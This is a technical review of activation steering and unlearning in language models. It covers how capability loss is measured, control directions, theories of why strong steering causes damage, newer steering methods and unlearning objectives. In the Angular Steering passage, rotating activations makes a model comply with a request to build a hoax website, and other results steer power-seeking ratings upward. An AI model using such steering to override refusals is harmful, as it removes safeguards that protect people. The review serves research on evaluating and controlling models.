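Suppose steering flips 10% of the answers to 1,500 questions but does no harm on average. The standard error is about 0.8 points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.6 points either side of the measured change. If the measured change is zero, the lower bound is −1.6, which fails a 1-point budget but easily meets a 3-point one. This harmless intervention would meet the 1-point budget about 23% of the time on one benchmark and about 1% of the time on three independent benchmarks. It would meet the 3-point budget on all three about 88% of the time. Weak steering probably flips fewer answers than this, but the calculation shows that results can improve sharply between a 1-point and a 3-point budget without any difference in real damage.

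A developer who needs a 1-point budget therefore needs more questions. At a flip rate of 10%, narrowing the interval to half a point on either side takes about 15,000 questions per benchmark. Kübler and colleagues detected a fall of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model by pooling about 20,000 questions from several benchmarks. Pooling makes a small general decline easier to detect, but it can hide a decline on a single benchmark.

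The comparison must also be question by question. If a model is right about half the time and 10% of its answers change from right to wrong or the reverse, treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions makes the standard error more than twice as large as it should be.

Rounding in a model's calculations can flip some answers between right and wrong even without an intervention. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unaltered Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same settings, 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the hardware or software that ran it raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Running the unaltered model twice measures this noise for a particular set-up, and using the same hardware and software before and after the intervention keeps it low.

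### What the protected suite missed

At the operating points Raj chose under the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of 6.63% and GSM8K scores fell by an average of 10.24 points. Both changes tended to be larger at higher relative doses, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the rise in perplexity and 0.57 for the fall in GSM8K scores. So if two operating points meet the budget and have similar target effects, the one with the lower relative dose is probably safer.

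The target effect transferred unevenly to other sets of questions as well as to free text. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, or the reverse, 14 of 16 effects were in the intended direction, but only nine were statistically clear. Where the effect was clear on the original subject, the median effect on the other subject was less than half as large. Steering against or towards hallucination transferred better to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where seven of eight effects were clear and in the intended direction.

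Steering can also change something other than the intended behaviour without this showing up on held-out questions in the same format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors built from questions that always used A for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", then reassigned the letters while keeping the vectors fixed. With the original letters, steering moved the score towards the target answer by 4.63, measured as a difference in log-likelihood. After the change, it still favoured the old letter by 3.00 to 4.13, while its effect on the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Much of the apparent success therefore came from favouring a letter. On another dataset of social judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem depends on the task. Raj's score followed the meaning of each answer whichever letter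 it had. A developer can reduce the risk further by mixing the letters when building the vector and changing them again in the final test.

### Showing that the direction matters

A large enough disturbance of any kind may change a model's answers. To show that an effect comes from the steering vector's direction, researchers compare it with control directions. Raj used three kinds, with 20 directions of each kind at each of the 109 operating points:

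| Control | What it keeps the same | Operating points where steering clearly beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size of the change | 105 of 109 |
| Vector built from shuffled labels | Size, examples and method of construction | 79 of 109 |
| Random direction matched on off-target disruption | Disruption of unrelated prompts | 92 of 109 |

"Clearly beat" means that the steering effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the control effects. With only 20 directions of each kind, this threshold is a rough guide and not a formal test. All three controls had average effects close to zero, compared with 12.4 points for steering.

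For the shuffled labels, Raj decided at random for each example which of the two answers counted as showing the behaviour. For the third control, Raj adjusted the strength of each random direction until it changed the model's output on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as steering did. The measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p₀(t) log [p₀(t) / p(t)]

where p₀(t) and p(t) are the probabilities of each possible next token t before and after the intervention. Matching on KL divergence is stricter than matching on length, because two vectors of the same length can disrupt the output by very different amounts.

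In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much such controls can prove. They steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and compared the steering vector with 960 control directions, all matched on KL divergence. They calculated each control's cosine similarity to the steering vector, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a perpendicular one and −1 for the opposite.

Random directions were a weak comparison. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, yet their average effect was 26.5% of the vector's. Directions with a cosine similarity to the vector of only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect. Beating random directions shows that the vector's direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well.

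Shuffled labels have the opposite weakness, because some of the resulting vectors closely resemble the steering vector. The differences between paired answers often share a common component. Shuffling reverses some of these differences at random, but their sum can still point mostly along or against that component, and rescaling restores its full strength. Using more examples does not help, because the common component and everything else shrink at the same rate. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity to the steering vector above 0.5. Four of 320 had a larger effect than the steering vector, and all four had a similarity above 0.8.

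This may explain why shuffled labels were the hardest control to beat in Raj's study. It also means that the near-zero average for shuffled labels is weak evidence, since vectors along the original direction and vectors against it cancel out. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of cosine similarities with the results, which requires no further model runs. They measured effect against similarity for only one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

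Vectors built for other purposes are another useful control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared task-specific vectors with others of equal length. In a Llama model, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.82 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector's effect was 0.54 and a random vector's was 0.18, but three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, the Qwen effect would have looked specific to the target vector.

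Controls on the steering direction cannot show that steering produces the intended behaviour. Luo and colleagues also tested steering against sycophancy on pairs of prompts in which the user was wrong in one and right in the other. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which suggests that steering had made the models more contrary, not more accurate. Tests using only prompts with a mistaken user would have missed this problem.

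### What to report

The evidence should match the claim. Gao and colleagues, for example, ask for free-text responses, scored separately from multiple choice, before anyone claims that steering controls what a model writes. For any operating point, a report should state:

- the exact model and version, and the prompt format;
- where the intervention acts, including the layer and token positions, with both the raw coefficient and the relative dose (for training, the data, number of steps and loss weights);
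- the target effect and collateral damage at every strength tested, including the unaltered model and the strengths that failed;
- the protected suite, with the number of questions and the answer format for each benchmark;
- the capability budget, and whether the developer set it before seeing the results;
- confidence intervals based on paired answers, with selection results kept separate from held-out results;
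- the controls, including the spread of their effects and their cosine similarity to the steering vector;
- the results for abilities outside the protected suite, control properties and free text, including any responses that were incoherent or never ended.

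## Activation steering

As the steering coefficient increases, the target effect usually grows quickly at first with little damage to capabilities, then more slowly with more damage. Two theoretical accounts from 2026 explain this pattern. Other recent work tries to improve the trade-off by changing how the vector alters the activation and which tokens and inputs it is applied to.

### Why damage grows with the coefficient

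In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop the idea that strong steering pushes activations outside their natural range. They assume that activations on ordinary text occupy only a small region of activation space, and that later layers become less reliable the further steering moves an activation from that region.

To separate the intended change from the damage, they use pairs of prepared answers, A⁺ with the behaviour and A⁻ without it, and calculate two scores:

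preference = log [P(A⁺) / P(A⁻)]

utility = log [U / (1 − U)], where U = P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)

Preference measures which of the two answers the model is more likely to give, and utility measures how likely it is to give either of them. In the earlier example, the two probabilities fall from 40% each to 2% and 1%, so preference rises from 0 to 0.69 and utility falls from 1.39 to −3.48.

Their model of the damage is a "validity" factor that shrinks as the coefficient m moves away from m₀, the value at which the activation is closest to the normal region:

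D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p)

L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops, and p sets how quickly it drops after that. All three constants can differ between positive and negative coefficients. The two scores then follow

preference = (am + b)D(m) + c

utility = fD(m) + g

where a measures how well the vector lines up with the behaviour and b, c, f and g are constants. While D(m) is close to 1, preference rises in a straight line and utility hardly changes. At larger coefficients D(m) falls, so utility declines and the gain in preference flattens or reverses.

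Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to results from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathy questions, power-seeking and ten everyday concepts. R² (the share of variation explained) was above 0.95 in most cases, though it was as low as 0.70 in one. Multiplying fine-tuned weight changes by a coefficient gave curves of the same shape. However, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants, which the researchers fitted to the same curves it describes. They also inferred validity from the model's output probabilities and did not measure how far activations were from the normal region. The results are therefore compatible with the account but do not establish that leaving the region causes the damage.

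Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the damage without assuming such a region. They analyse a simplified model that has learnt the next-token probabilities of its training data perfectly. The steering vector is the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. It follows from their definitions that a coefficient α changes the token's probability from p(z) to

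p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(t)e^(αM(t))

where the sum covers all tokens t. Suppose a model can write only three words and someone steers it towards sadness. The formula gives these probabilities for invented starting values:

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| misery | 2 | 1% | 26% | 84% | 98% |
| sad | 1 | 9% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| the | 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% | 0% |

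"Sad" belongs to the concept, but its probability rises and then falls because "misery" has a higher M and eventually displaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern and that tokens from the target concept peak at higher coefficients than other tokens. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability. Strong steering therefore concentrates probability on a few words, which would make text repetitive.

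They also calculate the rise in cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small coefficients it is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²

where V is the variance of M(z) across the possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small coefficient quadruples this damage, whereas the target effect starts out roughly proportional to the coefficient. This explains why the frontier is steep near the unsteered model, and it is a reason to test low coefficients at closer intervals than high ones.

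The quadratic rule fails at high coefficients. Real language models rescale their activations before later layers use them, so a very large steering vector dominates the result. The output then depends on the vector instead of the prompt, and the damage levels off because little capability remains.

In tests on eleven language models, the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero steering strength and flat at the extremes, as predicted. The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as expected. The share of responses that expressed the concept mostly followed the predicted S-shaped curve, but at some layers punctuation displaced the concept's words and the text degenerated. When middle layers were steered, the tokens that became most likely were generally not those with the highest M, so the simplified model predicts the shape of the change better than it predicts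 which tokens will dominate.

The theory implies that any steering raises the average loss. However, Xu and colleagues sometimes saw utility improve slightly under weak steering, and Yang and colleagues found that weak steering could improve untargeted abilities. These findings are compatible with the theory. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible average loss on its training text, so any change raises that average, but it can still improve performance on one task.

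### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length (or norm) of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, control the two separately:

h′ = βr[γs + √(1 − γ²)u]

Here r is the activation's original length, s is the steering vector rescaled to length 1, and u is the direction of the activation's component perpendicular to s. The result has a cosine similarity of γ to the steering vector, and β multiplies its length.

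Across seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, tested on truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets, simple classifiers could identify the concept almost equally well from the whole activation and from its direction alone, but performed close to chance when given only its length. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, accuracy on one sentiment dataset was 92.5% with the whole activation, 92.4% with only its direction and 53.4% with only its length.

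Length still affected the damage. The table gives the average improvement on the target task, in percentage points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text, as a multiple of its unsteered value.

| γ | Improvement, original length | Perplexity, original length | Improvement, 20% longer | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.10 | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.71 | 6.0 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.98 | 7.3 | 6.21 |
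| 0.7 | 3.5 | 151.8 | 4.8 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8 but still left it at 84 times the unsteered value, and the target effect was smaller than at γ = 0.3. The angle matters far more than the length here. Moving from 0.3 to 0.5 improved the task score by about a point but roughly quadrupled perplexity, so few developers would have reason to go beyond 0.3.

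Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information unrelated to the concept. Rotating an activation to γ = 0.7 without changing its length shrinks the perpendicular part to at most 71% of the activation's length, whereas adding a vector leaves that part intact. When they compared the two operations at the same high γ, addition usually kept perplexity lower and MMLU accuracy higher, but they did not test this explanation directly.

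However, restoring the original length after an ordinary addition made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle caused much higher perplexity than addition followed by rescaling, even when both had the same average γ and kept the original length. How the change is spread across tokens therefore also matters. A fixed coefficient spreads it especially unevenly in Gemma-2-9B, where the length of the last prompt token's activation typically varied by 53% between texts, compared with 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models.

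### Steering fewer tokens

A developer can also stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and ends after one or a few tokens. They tested it on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five target behaviours were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. To measure capability, they used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three behaviours and accuracy on the mathematics problems for the two formats.

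For each duration, they chose the strength with the largest target effect that kept at least 80% of the unsteered capability score. This limit is loose, since a model that scored 60% could fall to 48%, a loss of 12 points, whereas Raj's largest budget was 5 points.

Steering only the first one or five tokens often kept most of the target effect of steering every token, and usually preserved more capability. It also did about as well as gradually reducing the strength or adjusting it at each token. Prompting was effective at controlling sentiment and politeness and at making models put the answer in a box. Steering was better than prompting at producing refusals and at making models write the answer in plain text, which may go against a habit of boxing mathematical answers.

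Brief steering can have a lasting effect because a model continues from what it has already written. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led OLMo 3 7B to begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. But the effect on answer formats appeared after a long stretch of reasoning, so the steering may also have changed something inside the model that persisted. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

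A shorter intervention generally has to be stronger. Suppose a later token gives attention weights aᵢ to a set of steered tokens S, each steered with coefficient λ. Zhu and Zhu show that steering only token j has approximately the same effect on that attention output when its coefficient is

λ* = λ(Σ aᵢ) / aⱼ

where the sum covers S. With equal attention to five tokens, one token needs five times the coefficient. This agrees with *A Coin Flip Per Token*, in which the best coefficient tended to rise as the share of steered tokens fell.

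The advantage of short prefixes may be smaller than it appears, because the study tried only four additive strengths, each ten times the one before. Steering every token at an intermediate strength might have given a better trade-off. The safety test also counted refusals of harmful requests without checking whether the model refused harmless ones. This is a serious omission because the method can work by making the model start with an apology.

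### Steering only when the input calls for it

Most text needs no correction, so steering all of it causes avoidable damage. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, adjust the strength at every token:

h′ = [1 − g(h)]h + g(h)T(h)

T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. A small classifier at the same layer produces g(h), a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how closely the activation resembles those from undesired text. The intervention strengthens as g(h) rises, from almost no change near 0 to the full intervention near 1. For toxicity, 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences were enough to train the classifiers.

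The researchers tested three steering methods across a range of strengths, with and without DSAS, and compared the full curves. They also reported the lowest toxicity each method reached while perplexity rose by at most 5% and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 3% of its original value (about 2 points). The table shows these toxicity scores, in percent, for contrastive activation addition (CAA). It also includes CAST, an earlier method that switches steering fully on or off.

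| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with DSAS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.1 |

DSAS lowered toxicity within the same limits for all three steering methods in all three models. The steering strengths were chosen using the same results that the table reports, so the absolute scores are probably optimistic, but this applies to every method.

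Wikipedia text and MMLU questions are rarely toxic, so these tests mainly show that DSAS leaves harmless inputs alone and provide little evidence about text quality when steering is active. In one demonstration, the undesired subject was bananas. CAA with DSAS continued a story about a banana-eating monkey with confused text about numbered files, but it continued an unrelated story normally. Developers who use input-dependent steering should therefore measure fluency separately on the inputs that trigger it.

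### Protecting attention

Steering can also make a model overlook information in its prompt. Models use attention to draw on earlier tokens. Each token has a vector called a query, and each earlier token has a key. The dot product of the two determines how much attention the earlier token receives. Query steering replaces the query q with q + λr, which changes the score of token j by

λ(r · kⱼ) / √d

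where kⱼ is that token's key and d is the number of dimensions. Only differences between scores affect attention, so steering redirects it whenever r lines up with the differences between keys.

*Don't Lose Focus* shows that this redirection can be harmful. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of the attention. Query steering moved attention from these tokens to the others more often as λ rose. One steered model said that a mathematics problem did not give the price of a pizza, although the price was in the prompt.

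Preventing all redirection of attention protected the model's abilities but removed most of the steering effect. The paper's method, SKOP, prevents only harmful redirection. It finds the main directions in which the keys of heavily attended tokens differ from those of other tokens, and removes those directions from the steering vector r. It does this in the 20% of attention heads (the units that calculate attention) where steering would disturb attention most.

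An experiment on these heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct supports the explanation. The full vector raised a truthfulness score by 8.4 points and lowered average accuracy on two ability benchmarks by 29.1 points. The part of the vector that SKOP keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered accuracy by 6.0. The part it removes raised truthfulness by 1.7 points and lowered accuracy by 18.4.

The next table compares SKOP with other methods on the same model. The behaviour score is the average rating, from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The ability score is average accuracy on four benchmarks covering instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

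| Method | Behaviour score | Ability score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 59.6 | 75.2 |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 55.5 | 66.6 |
| CAA | 2.46 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Angular Steering | 2.12 | 49.7 | 60.5 |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 34.2 | 29.0 |

SKOP kept nearly all the effect of ordinary query steering with much less damage to capabilities. GSM8K scores still fell by 8.6 points on one model and 12.6 points on Gemma-9B. Gemma-9B's average ability score fell by 12% of its original value. On both models, the losses on GSM8K and HellaSwag would each exceed a 5-point limit.

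Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The steering method SKOP changed behaviour more effectively than LoRA and better preserved the model's abilities. LoRA's damage to those abilities grew with the number of training examples. But the study used one standard LoRA configuration on the small datasets typical of steering, so the result does not show that steering is generally better than fine-tuning.

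SKOP also outperformed query steering on long prompts. The researchers hid a fact in 16,000 tokens of text and steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks. The model found the fact 98% of the time without steering, 73% with query steering, and 88% with SKOP. Query steering produced the quotation marks in 36% of responses, and SKOP did so in 72%.

### Why reported losses disagree

Published estimates of the damage from steering range from almost none to a collapse in ability. Much of this range comes from how each study chose the steering strength. CAA reduced MMLU accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.3 points in the DSAS study, where the strength had to meet limits on perplexity and MMLU. Under Raj's 3-point budget, its average loss on GSM8K was about 10 points. In *Don't Lose Focus*, the loss on GSM8K was 61 points because the researchers chose the strength with the largest target effect,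 regardless of the damage, and steered at every layer, whereas Raj steered at only one.

Results are harder to reconcile for Angular Steering, which sets the strength by the angle of rotation. In Qwen2.5-7B, rotating activations to 20° made the model refuse to create a hoax website, 200° made it comply, and 300° made it offer a harmless alternative. *Angular Steering* reported that benchmark scores mostly held up at every angle, but *Don't Lose Focus* found clear losses with a version that rotates only activations already pointing towards the behaviour. GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.2% to 60.5% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 79.0% to 58.2% in Gemma-9B.

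A difference in strength cannot fully explain this, since the original study covered every angle. Its benchmarks had only 100 questions each, so if steering flips 10% of the answers, the margin of error is about 6 points. That could hide a moderate loss but probably not one of 15 to 21 points. The target behaviour is a more likely explanation. The original study steered refusal, whereas the later one reported average losses from steering truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, whose planes may overlap more with the directions the model uses for mathematics. Nobody has tested this by steering both sets of behaviours and measuring the losses on the same benchmarks.

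Sprejer and colleagues, by contrast, found severe losses on MMLU when they steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. The difference in method could partly explain why their results differ from those for Angular Steering. Amplifying a feature can lengthen an activation and push it outside its normal range, while rotation preserves its length. But Aparin and Gaintseva's results show that rotation can also be very damaging. To compare the two techniques, researchers would need to produce equally strong effects on the same behaviour and run the full MMLU test for both.

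### Some behaviours are easier to steer than others

The same method can affect some behaviours much more than others. In *Don't Lose Focus*, SKOP raised Llama's corrigibility rating by 1.25 points on the 4-point scale, power-seeking by 0.68 and wealth-seeking by 0.39. The increases in Gemma were similar, at 1.16, 0.63 and 0.37. This agreement suggests that the behaviours themselves differ in how easily SKOP can steer them. But with Angular Steering in Llama, the order was reversed, with increases of 0.24 to 0.33, so a ranking from one method may not apply to another.

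A behaviour that seems hard to steer may only need a better vector. Xu and colleagues compared simple vectors, made by subtracting average activations, with vectors they trained to favour the desired answer while keeping both answers probable. Their training loss was

λ⁺L⁺ + λ⁻L⁻ + w · max[0, θ − (L⁻ − L⁺)]

where L⁺ and L⁻ are the negative log probabilities of the answers with and without the behaviour. The first two terms preserve utility. The last term penalises the vector, with loss weight w, until preference reaches the margin θ.

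On the psychopathy questions, the simple vector raised Gemma's score from 50% to only 53%, while the trained vector raised it to 99%. The gap was much smaller for power-seeking, where the simple vector raised the rating from 1.87 to 2.95 out of 4 and the trained one raised it to 3.62. On ten everyday concepts, the simple vector scored 1.06 out of 2 and the trained one 1.65 on a combined measure of the concept, instruction following and fluency. An earlier training method scored 1.56, so most of that improvement came from training in general rather than from the newer method. A developer who gets a weak effect should therefore try a trained vector before raising the coefficient.

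## Unlearning

The strength of unlearning depends on the training objective as well as the number of training steps and the loss weights. With some objectives, training keeps changing the model to remove knowledge it has already lost.

### Three objectives

Gradient difference trains a model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. It minimises

L = −λL_f + L_r

where L_f and L_r are the averages of −log p over the answer tokens in the forget and retain sets, and λ is the forget weight. Developers often leave λ at 1 and adjust the learning rate or the number of steps. A common variant, KL minimisation, replaces L_r with the KL divergence between the original and altered models' next-token probabilities on the retain set.

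This objective's weakness is that L_f has no upper limit. If training has already reduced the typical probability of a forget-set token to one in a thousand, reducing it to one in a million achieves almost nothing useful but raises L_f by 6.9. With λ = 1, the total loss would still fall if L_r rose by 6, which would multiply perplexity on the retain set by about 400. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that weights and gradients can grow without control under this objective, and stabilises training by passing the trained weights through a bounded function.

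Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, introduced, reduces the push on answers that have already become unlikely. Let r be the probability of a forget-set answer divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Each answer then has the same gradient as in plain gradient ascent (gradient difference without the retain term), multiplied by

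w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start of training, r = 1, so w = 1. If training halves the probability of every token in a 30-token answer, the answer becomes about a billion times less likely. w then falls to 0.22 for β = 0.1 and almost to zero for β = 1. A smaller β therefore makes the intervention stronger, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. The basic version has no retain term, though developers can add one.

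Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations instead of output probabilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, the loss is

L = mean_f ‖h − cu‖² + α · mean_r ‖h − h₀‖²

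where mean_f and mean_r are averages over the forget and retain sets. The random direction u has length 1, c sets the length of the target vector, and α is the weight on retention. Training for longer, raising c or lowering α makes the intervention stronger.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows that RMU makes a model less confident about its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. It also finds that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. A fixed target length c may be too small there compared with the activations, so the paper's Adaptive RMU makes the length proportional to ‖h₀‖, much like a relative dose in steering.

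RMU may also do more than forgetting requires. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split its forget loss into two parts:

mean_f ‖h − cu‖² = ‖h̄ − cu‖² + mean_f ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation on the forget set. Reducing the first part moves this average to the target, and reducing the second removes the differences between activations. Suppose a model should forget that an author's father was a florist and her mother a game developer. If every activation ends up at the same point, later layers cannot tell the two questions apart, so the model has to answer both in the same way. Their own method, PINT, only penalises statistical dependence between an activation and the token that follows it. The model can then still give each parent a different, wrong occupation. PINT had the best trade-off on average across eight settings, though other groups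 have yet to confirm this.

### More steps or a larger forget weight

A single training step shows why stronger forgetting usually costs retention. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of L_f and L_r, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each loss fastest. One small step of gradient difference with learning rate η changes the losses by approximately

ΔL_f ≈ η(λ g_f·g_f − g_f·g_r)

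ΔL_r ≈ η(λ g_f·g_r − g_r·g_r)

The product g_f·g_r measures how far the two sets depend on the same weights in the same way. In an invented example, g_f·g_f is 4, and g_r·g_r and g_f·g_r are both 1. With λ = 1, the step raises the forget loss by 3η and leaves the retain loss unchanged. With λ = 3, it raises the forget loss by 11η and the retain loss by 2η. If g_f·g_r were zero, the retain loss would not rise at any λ.

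These formulas hold only for small steps, and the gradients change during training. Testing versions saved along the way shows how the trade-off develops. Many researchers do this with *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all the authors and then has to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Forget quality measures how closely its answers resemble those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors, and model utility measures its performance on everything else. In *TOFU*'s experiments, further updates could improve forget quality but reduced model utility.

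Training for too long can make both measures worse. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 5% of the authors, utility dropped quickly to zero, while forget quality rose briefly and then fell, because a model that writes gibberish does not resemble one that never saw the data. The later versions were therefore worse than earlier ones on both measures, and a developer who tested only the last would have missed the better ones. The researchers prove that NPO moves towards this collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent, and they obtained reasonable results with NPO even when forgetting half the authors.

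The size of the forget set also affects capability loss. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that gradient ascent and gradient difference quickly reduced utility when the forget set contained 5% or 10% of the authors covered by the dataset. The same number of passes through the data is therefore a stronger intervention when the forget set is larger.

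### The price of a forgotten point

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO to two models that had learnt about the authors in *TOFU*. The forget set had 200 questions about ten authors, and the retain set had 3,800 questions about the rest. They scored each answer by token F1, which is twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8% on the forget set and 50.2% on the retain set, and Qwen3-8B scored 43.6% and 43.4%.

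The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last column is the drop on the retain set divided by the drop on the forget set.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set | Retain points lost per point forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient difference | −6.3 | −1.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KL minimisation | −2.0 | +0.3 | No loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | −22.9 | −15.8 | 0.69 |
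| Qwen3-8B | Gradient difference | −22.7 | −11.3 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | KL minimisation | −26.8 | −24.3 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | −21.7 | −18.7 | 0.86 |

On Llama, no method beat another on both forgetting and retain-set performance. NPO produced the most forgetting, KL minimisation lost nothing on the retain set, and gradient difference came between them on both measures. The average retain-set loss per point of forgetting hides how quickly that rate rose. Going from KL minimisation to gradient difference lowered the retain score by 1.8 points for 4.3 more points of forgetting, a loss of 0.42 per point. Going from gradient difference to NPO lowered it by 14.3 for another 16.6 points of forgetting, a loss of 0.86 per point.

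On Qwen, KL minimisation had a ratio of retention loss to forgetting close to 1, meaning that the model lost about as much of what it should have kept as of what it should have forgotten. KL minimisation produced 4.1 points more forgetting than gradient difference, but 13 points less retention. Gradient difference did better than NPO on both measures, with slightly more forgetting and much more retention.

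These results do not show that gradient difference is the better algorithm. NPO ran for ten passes through the forget set without a retain term, while the other two methods ran for five passes with one. Each method was also tested at only one operating point per model. With the same learning rate and number of passes, gradient difference cut the forget-set score by 6.3 points on Llama and 22.7 on Qwen, so the same settings produced different intervention strengths on the two models. A longer gradient difference run on Llama might have matched NPO's forgetting with less capability loss, or might have collapsed.

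A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) trained models that process both images and text, using the same settings for different unlearning methods. Many results showed equal losses on the forget and retain sets, but the strongest methods did much better after a separate search for each method's settings. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) recommends choosing settings by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, which is low if either score is low. It also advises against tuning with scores that require a model retrained without the forget set, since a developer who had such a model would not need unlearning.

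The ranking can change again when the model is part of a larger system. When Lin and colleagues gave Qwen a memory store and a search tool, the version trained with KL minimisation went from the lowest forget-set score of the three (16.8%) to the highest (36.9%). Its retain-set score rose from 19.1% to 63.0%. Developers who plan to deploy an agent should therefore measure the frontier on the complete agent.

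### Choosing the data

A better training procedure can improve the whole trade-off frontier. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), for example, reports that changing how the weights are updated increases forgetting on *TOFU* while preserving utility. Better data can have the same effect, which Liu and colleagues call a data Pareto improvement. They start from a situation developers are likely to face, where a model has produced something undesirable and nobody knows which training examples are responsible.

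The RASLIK method calculates the gradient of the loss on the undesired output and compares it with the gradient for each training example. It puts the examples with the highest cosine similarity into the forget set and those with the most negative similarity into the retain set. Full gradients for a large model would take too much storage, so RASLIK compresses each one into a short list of random projections.

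The clearest gain came from a dataset that mixed 2,000 questions and answers about a virtual world with 20,000 ordinary instructions. Liu and colleagues used gradient difference to make Pythia-2.8B forget the virtual world. These are the ROUGE-L scores, in percent, for five ways of selecting the data:

| Selection method | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.0 | 50.6 |
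| Similar text embeddings | 42.1 | 48.5 |
| Shared keywords | 41.9 | 48.1 |
| RASLIK | 9.8 | 47.6 |
| True labels | 8.0 | 46.8 |

Compared with random selection, RASLIK reduced the forget score by 34 points and the retain score by only 3. It did almost as well at forgetting as selection based on the true labels, which developers would not normally have.

No other selection method dominated RASLIK in any of the eight combinations of two models, two datasets and two objectives. This is a weak test, because each method had only one operating point per combination. With OLMo-2-7B on one dataset and objective, four of the six selection methods were undominated, including random selection. Choosing the retain set carefully helped less consistently than the overall results suggest. Full RASLIK beat a version with the same forget set and a random retain set on both scores in four of the eight combinations,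 and on only one score in the other four.

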